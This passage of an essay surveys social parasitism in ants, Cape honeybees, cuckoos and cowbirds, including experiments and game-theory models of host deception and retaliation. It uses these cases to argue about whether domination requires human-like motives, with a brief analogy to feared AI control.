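An intruder first needs the colony's smell. Queens of parasitic *Lasius* species have been known to seize a host worker near the nest and rub it over their bodies. Photographs in *Novel Worker‐Like Behavior Observed in Gynes of the Social Parasite Tetramorium microgyna* show two such queens chewing captured workers, probably for the same purpose, and other photographs show *Lasius* queens whose invasions failed.

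Before invading a colony, a young queen of the Asian ant *Polyrhachis lamellidens* climbs onto a host worker and rubs its entire body. *Initial parasitic behaviour of the temporary social parasitic ant Polyrhachis lamellidens* reports that host-like cuticles (the outer surface of an ant) alone could trigger this rubbing in a laboratory. The queen can therefore start preparing for an invasion without a living host or a colony to invade.

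The exploiter need not be an ant either. *Acquisition of chemical recognition cues facilitates integration into ant societies* describes a silverfish that picks up the ants' smell by taking hydrocarbons from defenceless young ants. It has to keep replenishing them, because ants often attack, and sometimes kill, silverfish whose acquired smell has faded. The silverfish lives among the ants without taking over their colony, but its example suggests that exploiting a society's signals depends more on the victim being social than on the exploiter being social. This weakens the version of LeCun's argument that the raiding ants did not refute.

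A queen can enter another colony without taking control of it. In *Frequent Queen Replacement and Presence of Unrelated Queens in Colonies*, Cordonnier, Bachl and colleagues (2025) examined 33 nests of *Leptothorax gredleri*, a small European ant, each with at least two queens. In this species queens fight for rank, and normally only the top-ranking one lays eggs. Genetic tests showed that relatives often replaced the dominant queen. Unrelated queens also entered many nests and survived there, but their ovaries were undeveloped, and they rarely took over reproduction. Something in the colony prevents them from breeding. Cordonnier and colleagues suggest that fights for rank between queens could be a link between the peaceful adoption of extra queens and the habit of killing the resident queen.

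### Workers that kill their own queen

Reports from the early 1900s describe *Lasius* workers killing their own queen after a parasitic queen entered the nest. The cause was unknown until November 2025, when Taku Shimada, Yuji Tanaka and Keizo Takasuka described the mechanism in *Current Biology*. Shimada and Tanaka keep ants as a hobby. Shimada posted his observations on a blog in 2021, and Takasuka, an ecologist at Kyushu University who studies wasps that change how spiders build webs, found the post three years later.

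Shimada kept a newly mated queen of *L. orientalis* overnight with a few workers and cocoons of the host species, *L. flavus*, so that she picked up their smell. The next day he released her near the entrance of their colony. Most of the workers ignored her, and some fed her mouth to mouth. She flicked away any that attacked (Tomma, 2025, *Watch an invading queen ant trick workers into killing their mother*). After some hours she reached the resident queen, bent her abdomen forward, sprayed the resident queen with fluid and retreated. The workers began to attack their mother, and the attacks became fiercer each time the intruder returned to spray her again.

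Tanaka followed the same method with *L. umbratus* and a different host, and the workers there responded much faster.

| | *L. orientalis* | *L. umbratus* |
|---|---|---|
| Host species | *L. flavus* | *L. japonicus* |
| Sprays | About 15 over 20 hours | 2 |
| Workers' first response | Agitation that grew slowly | Immediate attack |
| Death of the host queen | After four days | Within about half a day |

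These figures come mainly from Kyushu University's *Parasitic matricide, ants chemically compel host workers to kill their own queen* (2025). The half-day figure comes from Science News' *This parasitic ant tricks workers into committing matricide*, which reports 16 sprays by *L. orientalis*. The two counts probably differ because only one includes the first spray.

In both colonies the workers dismembered their queen, then accepted the intruder and raised her young. The *L. orientalis* queen began laying eggs after about ten days. A year later the colony had about 3,000 workers, all of them hers. This matters because workers that accept a new queen may not rear her offspring, as the behavioural ecologist Christine Johnson told Science News.

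The evidence for the sequence of events is good, since the observers filmed it, but it comes from only two cases. Weisberger, in *Scientists uncover an ant assassination scheme that helps a parasitic queen rise*, describes one host colony for each species. Both colonies lived in captivity, and in both cases a person had arranged for the intruder to acquire the host colony's smell. Nobody knows how *L. orientalis* does this in the wild. Two successful takeovers also don't show how often such invasions fail.

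### What the spray does

The fluid smelled of formic acid, which many ants use to defend themselves and warn nestmates, but the researchers have not confirmed its identity by chemical analysis. In Kyushu University's Japanese account of the study, *社会寄生性ケアリ2種はホストワーカーに実母である女王の殺害を強要する* (2025), they attribute the queen's death to her workers' attacks rather than to the acid, because the violence increased with each spray. Takasuka has proposed putting synthetic formic acid on a queen to test whether the acid alone can provoke the killing.

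Even if the fluid is formic acid, it could work in at least two ways. Takasuka thinks a large dose makes the workers treat their queen as a danger to the colony. In Tomma's account, the fluid changes her usual odour, so the workers treat her as a stranger. The ant researcher Erik Frank gave a similar explanation in Michigan Public's *Why some ant colonies get tricked into killing their own queens* (2025), saying that "to them, it would no longer be the queen".

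Gizmodo's *This Parasitic Ant Uses Mystery Goo to Turn Colonies Against Their Queen* quotes Shimada's blog, where he remarked that the fluid had presumably hit workers near the queen too, yet no ants attacked them. This complicates the alarm explanation, because if the smell of acid alone triggered the attack, those workers should have been targets as well. Perhaps they received too little acid, or perhaps it triggers an attack only when combined with a queen's own scent. Spraying workers and queens with equal doses could help distinguish these possibilities.

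The workers may already have tended to kill queens under some conditions. Ant workers sometimes kill their mother when a colony has produced several queens, or when a single queen is no longer fertile. Workers of the Argentine ant execute many of their queens, and *Cuticular hydrocarbons correlate with queen reproductive status* links these executions to differences in the queens' hydrocarbons. A parasite that disturbs a queen's smell could therefore set off a response that evolved for other reasons, although in the *Lasius* cases, unlike the others, only the parasite benefits.

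This would also make the method easier to evolve. The two parasites belong to separate branches of *Lasius*, where social parasitism appears to have evolved independently, so Takasuka and his co-authors regard the spraying as convergent evolution. But both lineages probably inherited formic acid, and workers that respond to it, from the ancestors they share with their hosts, so each needed only to evolve a new use for them. *L. reginae*, from the same parasitic branch as *L. umbratus*, instead throttles the host queen itself, according to Myrmecological News Blog's *Ant keepers contribute to the science of colony foundation by parasitic Lasius*. Having the workers kill the host queen may be safer for the intruder, although Shimada saw some workers bite at the *L. orientalis* queen after she sprayed.

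The Japanese account describes the killing as an extended phenotype, Richard Dawkins's term for an effect that genes have outside the body that carries them. Host workers perform the attack, but the parasite's genes influence when it happens, and those genes spread if the takeover succeeds. This explains why the behavior evolved without referring to what either ant wants. It does not explain why the hosts have not evolved to ignore the spray, but a worker that ignored alarm chemicals would be less useful against ordinary enemies, and *L. orientalis* is so rare that most host colonies may never meet one.

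### Polyergus queens and the smell of the dead queen

A young queen of *Polyergus*, the Amazon ants whose workers raid for pupae, takes over a host colony by killing its queen. *Role of early experience in ant enslavement* describes her as initially odourless, so host workers don't detect her. During the attack she acquires the host queen's hydrocarbons by physical contact, and the workers then accept her as their own queen. *Genetic and chemical divergence among host races of a socially parasitic ant* gives the same account, citing work by Johnson, Vander Meer and Lavine.

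Killing the host queen both removes a rival and gives the parasite queen a chemical disguise, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes the workers accept her. Because the hydrocarbons pass by contact, the long struggle before the death may matter more for acceptance than the death itself. The death does make the takeover last, because a surviving host queen would keep laying eggs.

In other parasitic species, an invading queen can be accepted without killing the host queen herself. The *Lasius* queens kept their distance while the host workers killed their own queen. *Harpagoxenus* queens drive out all the adults and keep only the brood, which emerges among the invaders and learns their smell. A *Polyergus* queen cannot rely on such learning at first, because she has to live with adult workers that have never met her kind.

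### Control without a model of the victims

Told as a story, a *Lasius* takeover sounds like a conspiracy in which an intruder disguises herself, incriminates the ruler, waits out of sight and returns to claim the nest. Takasuka uses similar language about the parasite in The Debrief's *Watch as this parasitic ant queen deploys a chemical weapon* (2025): "She knows the odor of formic acid is very dangerous".

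She need not know this, because a tendency to back away from the smell would produce the same retreat. The *Polyrhachis* experiment shows that at least one other step in a takeover can depend on a very simple trigger, but the later steps have not been tested in the same way. It is also unclear how far a queen adjusts to events. *L. orientalis* sprayed many times and the response was slow, while *L. umbratus* sprayed twice and the response was fast. Both queens might have followed a rule such as "spray again if the resident queen is still alive", or the species might differ in how much they spray.

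The parasitic ant *Myrmica karavajevi* is a clearer case because the individual that benefits can do almost nothing. The species copies its hosts' chemical cues and the sounds they use to communicate. In rescue experiments reported in *The Inquiline Ant Myrmica karavajevi Uses Both Chemical and Vibroacoustic Deception Mechanisms*, host workers carried the parasite's pupae to safety before any of their own brood, even the pupae of their future queens, the colony's most valuable young. A pupa can't walk, feed or plan. The workers rescue it first because it gives off signals that mimic the hosts' own.

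A social parasite can deceive its hosts without thinking about their beliefs, as a human impostor would have to, because over many generations natural selection has preserved the smells, sounds and movements that happened to produce useful responses. The workers already perform the complex tasks, including defending the nest and caring for the brood, and the parasite only has to redirect them. This is stronger evidence than the raids against a link between domination and human-like psychology, because an individual gains control of a whole society without outfighting or understanding it. Its control is fragile because it depends on the workers' responses, and a parasite adapted to one host's signals may fail with another's.

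### The Cape honeybee clone

Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, can take over another colony without a queen of their own. The subspecies lives in the far south of South Africa, and its workers can enter colonies of a neighbouring subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, and breed there.

They can do this because their eggs develop unusually. A fertilised bee egg, with two sets of chromosomes, normally becomes a female, and an unfertilised egg, with one set, becomes a male. In a Cape worker's egg, two nuclei formed during cell division fuse and restore the second set, so the egg develops into a female without a father, a process called thelytoky. Wallberg, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees*, report that it occurs in over 99% of eggs from reproducing Cape workers, compared with under 1% in other subspecies.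 The daughters are nearly genetic copies of their mother.

Other traits make these workers better parasites. Their ovaries contain 10 to 20 egg-producing tubes, compared with one to five in other workers. Those that lay eggs live for three to five months instead of about six weeks, and produce pheromones like a queen's. They also escape much of the sterilising effect of the resident queen's pheromones.

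Wallberg and colleagues compared the genomes of 10 Cape bees with those of 20 other African honeybees to look for the genes responsible. The populations were very similar overall, and only 45 of about six million variable DNA positions separated all the Cape bees from all the others. These 45 lay in or near four genes. Several other regions showed signs of strong recent selection in Cape bees, some containing genes linked to hormones, ovary activation and chromosome separation. Earlier work had proposed a single genetic switch, but a follow-up study failed to confirm the suggested mutation. In 2019, Aumer and colleagues again attributed the change to a single letter of DNA. One mutation could start the process even if many genes determine how well a parasite does afterwards.

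In their native range, most Cape bees still reproduce sexually, and workers lay few eggs while a queen is present. Around 1990, beekeepers took hives of Cape bees north into *scutellata* country. By moving hives between sites, they brought parasitic workers within reach of colonies that the workers could not easily have reached alone. *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies* (Neumann and Pirk, 2019) reports that the parasites now destroy thousands of colonies a year. All the parasitic workers in the *scutellata* range carry the genetic signature of a single worker, whose descendants have spread over about 275,000 square kilometres.

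Within a colony, the parasites lay eggs that the host workers rear. The parasites' daughters also lay eggs, and the host queen disappears. No new host workers then replace the old ones, and since the parasites do little or no foraging, the colony dwindles and dies. A *Lasius* takeover ends differently because the new queen's daughters work.

Selection favoured the parasites that reproduced most, regardless of how long the host survived, so this destructive behaviour spread. Cape workers vary greatly in their ability to dominate reproduction, and the lineage that spread was probably the one that produced queen-like secretions fastest and best resisted the host queen's signals. A less aggressive lineage might have kept its hosts alive longer, but it would have reproduced less than this one inside the same hive.

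The parasites still do not share the work, which is more puzzling now that they all belong to one clone. By Hamilton's rule, a worker should lose very little genetically by foraging for her near-identical relatives. But the clone has little inherited variation for selection to act on and has had only a few decades to evolve. A lineage that kills each host can also keep spreading as long as new hosts are easy to find.

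Hosts have some defence. Neumann and Pirk introduced 50 newly emerged workers from each of three groups into four *scutellata* hives, counted the survivors for ten days, then repeated the test with new bees 36 hours later. Between the first and second rounds, the average daily loss rose from 19.7% to 39.4% for clone workers, from 16.8% to 31.4% for other Cape workers, and from 13.8% to 21.3% for unrelated *scutellata* workers. Because losses rose in all three groups, part of the change may have been general wariness, but the hives removed clone workers fastest.

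Cape workers need an average of 6.5 days to become reproductively active, and the hives ejected most of the parasites well before that. This defence often fails in the field, where colonies do die. A hive has to find every intruder in time, because a single worker that stays long enough to lay can produce daughters that do the same.

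## Cuckoos and cowbirds

Some birds also have their young raised by others, usually a single pair rather than a whole colony. Dearborn and Lichtenstein (2002) put these brood parasites at about one percent of bird species. According to *The evolution of brood parasitism in birds* (2025), species that never raise their own young evolved seven separate times, in five families, including three times among cuckoos. One parasitic species can use many hosts, and *Three sympatric host nestlings eavesdrop on cuckoo nestling distress calls* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 276 host species for the common cuckoo.

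Cuckoos are a useful test of LeCun's later argument that the drive to dominate comes from living in social groups. Ants and honeybees are highly social, so they could not test it well. A common cuckoo grows up without parents or siblings of its own species and does not live in a ranked group as an adult.

### A chick that empties the nest

A female common cuckoo usually removes at least one egg from the host's nest when she lays her own. Her chick hatches naked and blind. About two days later it starts to work its way under the eggs and chicks beside it. It balances each one in the hollow of its back, braces its legs against the nest wall and heaves it over the rim. The chick usually stops doing this when it is about five days old, and by then it is normally alone.

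Evicting eggs seems an odd job for a newborn, since the mother could throw out the whole clutch far more easily, and so could an older cuckoo chick, which is bigger than its nestmates. Anderson, Moskát and colleagues (2009), in *Egg Eviction Imposes a Recoverable Cost of Virulence in Chicks*, measured how the effort affects the chick's growth. They worked in Hungarian reed beds where cuckoos lay in the nests of great reed warblers. In 21 nests they left the warbler eggs for the cuckoo chick to push out, and in 17 they removed the eggs at hatching. Then they weighed and measured the chicks, daily if the weather allowed.

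Before eviction began, chicks with eggs to push out and chicks without grew equally fast. The chicks without eggs were on average 2.4 grams heavier on days 3 to 5 and 4.8 grams heavier on days 6 to 8, a difference of 10 to 20%. After that the difference faded. At the last weighing before they left the nest, the chicks that had evicted eggs averaged 84.8 grams and the others 85.6 grams. Both groups left after 18 or 19 days.

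Only seven chicks in each group reached that last weighing, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting harm to the evicting chicks. It also left open whether eviction attracts predators. Predators took 8 of 15 nests with evicting chicks and 3 of 14 of the others. That difference could be chance, but there were too few nests to rule out a real risk. Eviction can also be more harmful to cuckoo chicks in other hosts' nests. Redstarts nest in cavities, where cuckoo chicks often fail to get everything out and die as a result.

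The benefit of eviction is much larger than the temporary loss of weight. A cuckoo chick that shares the nest with host young grows more slowly, and with some host species it usually dies, whereas a chick that has emptied the nest gets all the food. Hamilton's rule explains why selection does not act against the behaviour. A warbler chick that threw out its siblings would destroy copies of its own genes, but a cuckoo chick destroys none because it is unrelated to its victims (*r* = 0).

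The cuckoo chick clears the nest in the first few days after hatching, when the host parents are already committed to feeding and its rivals are still small or unhatched. Many hosts desert a nest whose only egg is foreign, so a mother cuckoo that removed the whole clutch herself would usually lose her own egg too. A chick that waited until it was stronger would have to compete for food in the meantime.

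The chick needs very little understanding to evict its nestmates. It cannot see what it is pushing, and it has had no chance to learn from another cuckoo. In a separate experiment, some of Anderson's co-authors kept putting artificial eggs back into redstart nests, and the work of evicting them slowed the cuckoo chicks' growth. A hard egg-shaped object against the skin is apparently enough to trigger the pushing. Something inside the chick drives it to push, so it may have a motive in the broad sense, but nothing suggests that it has any idea of a rival.

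### One chick that sounds like a brood

Parent birds judge how much food to bring partly from the open mouths they see, and after a cuckoo chick evicts the host's eggs or young, the nest has only one. Yet a pair of reed warblers brings a single cuckoo chick about as much food as it would bring to four young of its own.

A cuckoo chick soon outgrows its foster parents. In 1998, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether its size explains how fast they feed it, by replacing reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick about as big as a cuckoo chick. The warblers fed these chicks no faster than they would have fed one chick of their own.

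The researchers then compared chicks' begging calls. A lone reed warbler chick called about 0.3 times a second, and a whole brood about 3.6 times. A single cuckoo chick called 5.6 times a second and sounded to humans like a nest full of hungry warblers. Blackbird and thrush chicks called only about once a second.

To test whether the sound made the difference, Davies, Kilner and Noble put a small loudspeaker beside nests that held a single blackbird or thrush chick. When it played the calls of a cuckoo chick or a warbler brood, the foster parents raised their feeding rate to match the rate for a cuckoo. To check that the loudspeaker itself was not responsible, the researchers also played the calls of one warbler chick, which had no such effect.

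*How selfish is a cuckoo chick?* rules out two other explanations for the chick's fast calling. The calls do not serve to stop the hosts from rejecting the chick, because the display rose and fell with hunger and its only effect was to bring food. The chick also does not need more food than a brood of warblers, because it grew at about the same rate as four warbler chicks together and more slowly than a blackbird chick. It has to exaggerate its calls because parents this small would otherwise bring too little food to a single mouth.

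Honest chicks could presumably call faster too, but a warbler chick that did so would use the extra energy alone and share the extra food with its siblings, some of which might reach the parents first. The cuckoo chick has evicted its nestmates, so it needs the exaggerated call and gets all the food the call brings.

Some cuckoo chicks adjust their calls to the host. In Australia, Horsfield's bronze-cuckoos usually grow up in the nests of superb fairy-wrens, and newly hatched cuckoos beg like fairy-wren chicks. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* reports that when researchers moved such chicks to the nests of buff-rumped thornbills, the pitch range and length of their calls changed over the following days until the calls closely resembled those of thornbill chicks. A chick could do this simply by varying its calls and repeating whichever ones bring food. This kind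 of learning by reward would not require any notion of what a thornbill is.

This flexibility has limits. Bronze-cuckoos raised by scarlet robins do not come to sound like robins. In West Africa, Levaillant's cuckoos match the calls of their main host, the brown babbler, but those raised by blackcap babblers mostly sound like those raised by brown babblers. *Host‐Specific Vocal Similarity in Fledgling Levaillant's Cuckoos and Babblers in West Africa* suggests that the young cuckoos may be unable to make the right sound, or that blackcap babblers may feed them regardless of how they sound, in which case a better match would bring no advantage.

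### A host on which the call fails

The cuckoo's call triggers responses that the parents already have, much as a parasitic ant queen's chemicals do in a host nest. It should therefore fail on birds that respond differently. In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found such a case in barn swallows, although they had expected the opposite.

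Common cuckoos rarely use barn swallows as hosts. In the nature reserve in north-eastern China where Tian and colleagues worked, an earlier survey had found no cuckoo eggs in 349 swallow nests, though a nearby village had more recently had about one parasitized nest a year. The team fixed a loudspeaker near swallow nests with chicks 12 or 13 days old and counted the parents' feeding visits for an hour at a time, first in silence and then while playing different chicks' calls in random order. The calls came from swallow chicks, cuckoo chicks raised by Oriental reed warblers and, in the last year of the study, a cuckoo chick raised by swallows.

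Male swallows made fewer feeding visits when they heard either kind of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females fed less only when they heard the calls of cuckoos raised by warblers. Calls that make warblers feed more can therefore make swallows feed less, so the chicks of a cuckoo adapted to warblers might get less food in swallow nests.

The experiment has weaknesses. The speaker played the cuckoo calls a few decibels more quietly than the swallow calls, and the recording of the swallow-raised cuckoo was of a single chick, made on a mobile phone. The calls of extra swallow chicks did not produce a consistent change across the years either, so it is unclear how well this method would have detected an increase. Familiarity with the parasite cannot be the whole explanation. In other studies that Tian and colleagues cite, red-winged blackbirds in North America fed more when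 they heard common cuckoo chicks, and great tits fed more when they heard chicks of the shiny cowbird, which does not parasitise them. Whether a cuckoo chick's calls bring it more food depends on how each host species decides how much to bring, which the chick does not control.

### How hosts fight back

Hosts resist before the chick hatches. In *Fast and furious*, researchers filmed 168 successful visits by laying cuckoos at 102 nests. Hosts attacked the cuckoo in 91 of the 104 cases where they spotted it, but they rarely stopped it, and then only temporarily. Cuckoos under attack laid faster and left immediately, while those that weren't attacked often lingered. Attacks can still be dangerous, and great reed warblers sometimes kill a cuckoo.

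A female cuckoo's call can also make hosts leave their nest. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022) played the calls of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a dove to Oriental reed warblers sitting on eggs. The warblers left the nest more often after the female cuckoo's bubbling call than after the male cuckoo's or the dove's. Other researchers think that the female's call imitates the sparrowhawk, which preys on small birds. Wang, Ma and colleagues doubt this, because the two calls differ greatly and one of their two warbler populations barely reacted to the hawk's. They suspect that the rapid rhythm alone alarms the birds.

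The most effective defence is to throw out the foreign egg, and this has led some parasites to evolve eggs that look like their hosts'. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* gives the example of the black cuckoo in South Africa, whose eggs match those of its hosts, a group of shrikes that reject eggs unlike their own. Rejection tends to be stronger where parasites are common. *Dynamics of evolutionary succession and coordination between opposite adaptations in cuckoo hosts* reports that magpie-robins threw out about half of the badly matched model eggs that researchers gave them, while shamas, which suffer less from cuckoos, threw out 13 to 23%.

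Yet many hosts, including most hosts of North American cowbirds, accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Biologists have long had two explanations. The evolutionary lag view is that these hosts have not had enough time to evolve a defence. The equilibrium view is that they do better without one, because a bird that rejects odd eggs will sometimes throw out its own. *Egg Retrieval as a Cognitive Indicator in Cuckoo Hosts* describes how harmful such mistakes can be. A third explanation is that parasites punish hosts that reject their eggs.

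### Punishment for throwing out an egg

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1979 that some parasites return to a nest and, if their egg is gone, destroy the host's brood. The host would then do better to accept the egg. Zahavi disliked the usual account, in which parasites always cheat, and thought his own was more honest. He summarized it to Kuznik (1997), in *Bullies of the Bird World*, as "I am strong, and it is good for you to comply".

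Critics thought the idea made no evolutionary sense. Destroying the nest takes effort and harms the host, but it can't save the parasite's egg, which is already lost. A parasite that moved on to another nest would avoid that effort.

Manuel Soler and three colleagues nevertheless looked for the behaviour in southern Spain, where great spotted cuckoos lay in magpie nests. These cuckoo chicks do not evict their nestmates, so magpies can raise some of their own young beside them. Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers removed the cuckoo eggs from 29 nests and left them in 28 others. Sixteen of the nests without cuckoo eggs were later destroyed, compared with three of the nests that kept them. The result surprised Soler, who had never seen these cuckoos attack a nest.

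Kuznik found other specialists unconvinced. Many people had watched cuckoo nests for years without noticing anything like it, and searches among great spotted cuckoos in Israel and common cuckoos in Japan had found nothing. The Spanish study also had no comparison group of nests protected from cuckoos, so it could not establish that cuckoos were responsible.

Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, ran the missing experiment with the brown-headed cowbird and one of its hosts, the prothonotary warbler, a small songbird that nests in holes and accepts cowbird eggs. The warblers nested in boxes in a flooded forest in Illinois, mounted on greased poles that kept out nearly all other predators. Both species could enter through a 44-millimetre hole, but the researchers could shut cowbirds out by inserting a piece of card that narrowed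 it to 32 millimetres, which still admitted the warblers.

They followed 182 nests, each belonging to a different pair, and handled them all in the same way.

| Cowbird eggs | Cowbirds could enter | Nests | Nests wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laid, then removed by researchers | Throughout | 46 | 56% |
| Laid and left in place | Throughout | 32 | 6% |
| None laid | Throughout | 72 | 20% |
| Laid, then removed by researchers | Until incubation began | 16 | 0% |
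| None laid | Never | 16 | 0% |

The fourth group is the important control. Those warblers also lost the cowbird eggs, as the first group did, but cowbirds could no longer enter their nests. If losing the eggs had made warblers abandon or damage their own clutches, some of these nests would have failed this way too, and none did. Hoover and Robinson did not see cowbirds do the damage, but they could find no other animal that would explain the pattern, and other researchers have filmed female cowbirds destroying clutches elsewhere.

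Rejection reduced the warblers' breeding success. Nests that lost their cowbird eggs but remained accessible to cowbirds produced 60% fewer young warblers than nests that kept the eggs. The results also answer the critics' objection, because a cowbird can benefit through the next egg it lays. Twenty of the affected pairs built replacement nests, and Hoover and Robinson found cowbird eggs in 85% of these, compared with 36% of other nests from the same period.

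### Farming

If a cowbird finds a clutch too far advanced for its own egg to hatch in time, destroying the clutch makes the hosts start again, and the cowbird can lay in the new nest at the right moment. Biologists call this "farming", so a cowbird that wrecks a nest might not be punishing the hosts. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report that common cuckoos also do this.

Hoover and Robinson designed their groups to separate the two explanations. If cowbirds only farmed, they should have wrecked nests that had never held a cowbird egg as often as nests that had lost one. Instead, they wrecked 20% of the nests that had never held one and 56% of those that had lost one. Hoover and Robinson concluded that cowbirds do both.

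Part of the gap might arise because a cowbird knows the location of any nest it has laid in, whereas cowbirds may never have found some of the 72 nests without cowbird eggs. Cowbirds following a single rule, such as "destroy any known nest that does not contain my egg", would then destroy a larger share of the nests in the first group than in the third. The host would suffer the same loss, and the effect on its evolution could be much the same. The experiment shows that removing the egg raises the risk to the nest, as the mafia hypothesis requires, but it does not show that cowbirds treat a nest where their egg was rejected differently from any other known nest without their egg.

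It is also unclear how common either behaviour is. Nest boxes are easy to find and revisit, so both may be rarer at natural nests. Programmes that cut cowbird numbers to protect other songbirds have often failed to reduce nest losses, so cowbirds may not destroy many nests in those places. Prothonotary warblers do not throw out cowbird eggs, so people removed the eggs in this experiment, and it could not test whether punishment changes the warblers' behaviour.

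### When punishment pays

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, used game theory to study when retaliation could evolve. In their simplest model, one kind of parasite moves to a new host after a rejection, while the other destroys the clutch and lays again in the same host's next nest. Some hosts accept the first egg, some reject it but accept after punishment, and some always reject.

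A host's success is the number of its own young that it raises, less some costs. Suppose that a pair lays four eggs. The parasite's visit costs the pair one egg, raising the foreign chick costs the equivalent of another, and replacing a destroyed clutch costs the equivalent of one more. The model then gives these results:

| Host's response | If the parasite moves on | If the parasite retaliates |
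|---|---|---|
| Accept at once | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 |
| Reject, then accept after punishment | 4 − 1 = 3 | 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
| Always reject | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 |

The best response depends on how likely the parasite is to retaliate. Let *q* be the probability that the egg in the nest comes from a retaliator. Accepting at once always yields 2, while rejecting first and giving in later yields on average

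3 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* = 3 − 2*q*.

If one visitor in five retaliates, rejecting first yields 2.6 and is the better choice. If four in five retaliate, it yields 1.4 and the host should accept at once. The two are equal at *q* = 1/2. In general, accepting at once is better when

*q* > *c*ₙ / (*c*ₙ + *c*ᵣ),

where *c*ₙ is the cost of raising the foreign chick and *c*ᵣ the cost of replacing the clutch. The more a new clutch costs, the fewer retaliators it takes to make acceptance worthwhile.

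Retaliation also takes time, because the parasite has to revisit nests. Suppose that a retaliator can therefore lay only 18 eggs a season, while other parasites lay 20. If every host always rejects, neither parasite has any young. If every host rejects the first egg but accepts the next one after punishment, the retaliator has 9 young and the other parasite has none. If every host accepts at once, the retaliator has 18 young and the other has 20. With these numbers, a retaliator has more young than other parasites as long as some hosts can change their response and fewer than about 68% accept at once.

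Each side's best behaviour therefore depends on what the other is doing, and the populations cycle. When few parasites retaliate, hosts that reject first do best and become common. Retaliators then do well against them and spread. Once retaliators are common, hosts that accept at once do better, and when most hosts accept at once, retaliators do worse than parasites that don't retaliate. The model has a balance point, but any small disturbance drives the populations away from it. A biologist who studied one population for a few years might therefore find plenty of retaliation or almost none. This could account for some of the failed searches, though no one has observed a full cycle in the wild.

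The model is an answer to the critics only if hosts can already change their response, and it is hard to explain how that ability first evolved. Retaliation benefits parasites only when hosts give in after punishment, but the ability to give in doesn't help hosts until enough parasites retaliate. Abou Chakra and colleagues suggest that hosts may have evolved this flexibility for another reason, such as defending their nests against ordinary predators, and that parasites later exploited it. This is plausible, but flexibility has no disadvantages in the model, so it may have been harder to evolve than the model implies.

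In *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) added farmers to their model. These parasites destroy a host's clutch before laying their own eggs. A host gains nothing by accepting a farmer's egg, because the farmer has already done the damage and will not return to check on the egg. Acceptance evolved only when retaliating parasites were also present, or when recognising and removing an egg harmed the host more than raising the foreign chick.

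Another model with both behaviours gives the opposite result, that hosts should always reject parasitic eggs. The two models differ on whether a retaliator is especially likely to return to the host it punished. If it isn't, giving in doesn't protect the host, and another parasite may benefit instead. Hoover and Robinson found that cowbirds laid in 85% of the new nests, but they did not establish that the same cowbird had wrecked the old nest. Genetic tests on the eggs could show which females laid them.

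The same arithmetic explains why the common cuckoo has to depend on deception and cannot coerce its hosts with threats. Its chick kills the entire brood, so a host that accepts the egg raises none of its own young from that nest. In the table, the 2 for accepting becomes 0, and punishment cannot make rejection worse than that. Threats can work only when a host that accepts the egg can still raise some of its own chicks, as hosts of great spotted cuckoos and brown-headed cowbirds can.

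### What an adult parasite has to know

Retaliation requires much less understanding than the word "mafia" implies. A female cowbird has to remember where she laid, return, notice that her egg is missing and destroy what is in the nest. The host doesn't need to connect its loss with the egg it threw out, because in the model it only needs a tendency to accept the next parasitic egg after losing a clutch.

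Cowbirds are well capable of this kind of memory. Females often keep to a breeding area of less than ten hectares and return to it in later years. They lay at most one egg a day and must time it to the host's own laying, so they watch many nests at different stages. In 1993, David Sherry and colleagues found that the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering places, is larger in female brown-headed cowbirds than in males, which do not search for nests. Sherry's group later found in an experiment that females also remember locations more accurately than males.

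Cowbirds therefore come closer than most of the ants to the kind of control that people fear from AI, because they change their behaviour when the other party resists. Their brains learn and remember, so they are poor evidence that flexible control is possible without such a brain. They are better evidence that it requires neither a status hierarchy nor a wish to rule, since all a female gains from a warbler's submission is a place for her next egg.

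Nobody has shown that a female cowbird destroys a nest because she plans to lay an egg in its replacement. Hoover and Robinson found that late in the season, after cowbirds had stopped laying in warbler nests, they destroyed none of the 17 accessible nests without cowbird eggs. A bird that planned ahead would spare these nests because it would have no egg to lay in the replacements, but so would a bird that lost interest in nests when its breeding hormones fell. An experimenter could try to separate the two explanations by keeping some females in breeding condition while preventing the hosts from nesting again. A female that planned ahead might learn to spare those hosts' nests, while one that followed a simple rule would keep destroying them.

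## Dominance hierarchies in animals

Unlike cuckoos and cowbirds, which exploit other species, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves compete mainly within their own group and meet the same rivals every day. LeCun likens these animals' drives to ours, so the objection that domination requires human-like motives should be strongest for ranked groups like theirs. But hens, wasps and fish also form hierarchies, and biologists can explain much of how ranks arise without assuming that any animal wants to be at the top.

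### The pecking order

Research on dominance hierarchies began when Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe, a ten-year-old Norwegian boy, recorded which hens in a yard pecked which. *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) reports that he learned to tell the birds apart and found that a few "despots" could peck all the others, while every other bird pecked the hen at the bottom. He published the results in 1922, calling the ranking a *Hackliste*, which became "pecking order" in English.

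If hen A pecked hen B, B did not peck A. A was not always the stronger, bigger or older bird. Two hens seemed to settle which would peck the other when they first met, and this order held unless some rare incident reversed it (Holme, 2022, *Universality out of order*). Schjelderup-Ebbe thought that luck or a moment's courage often decided the first meeting.

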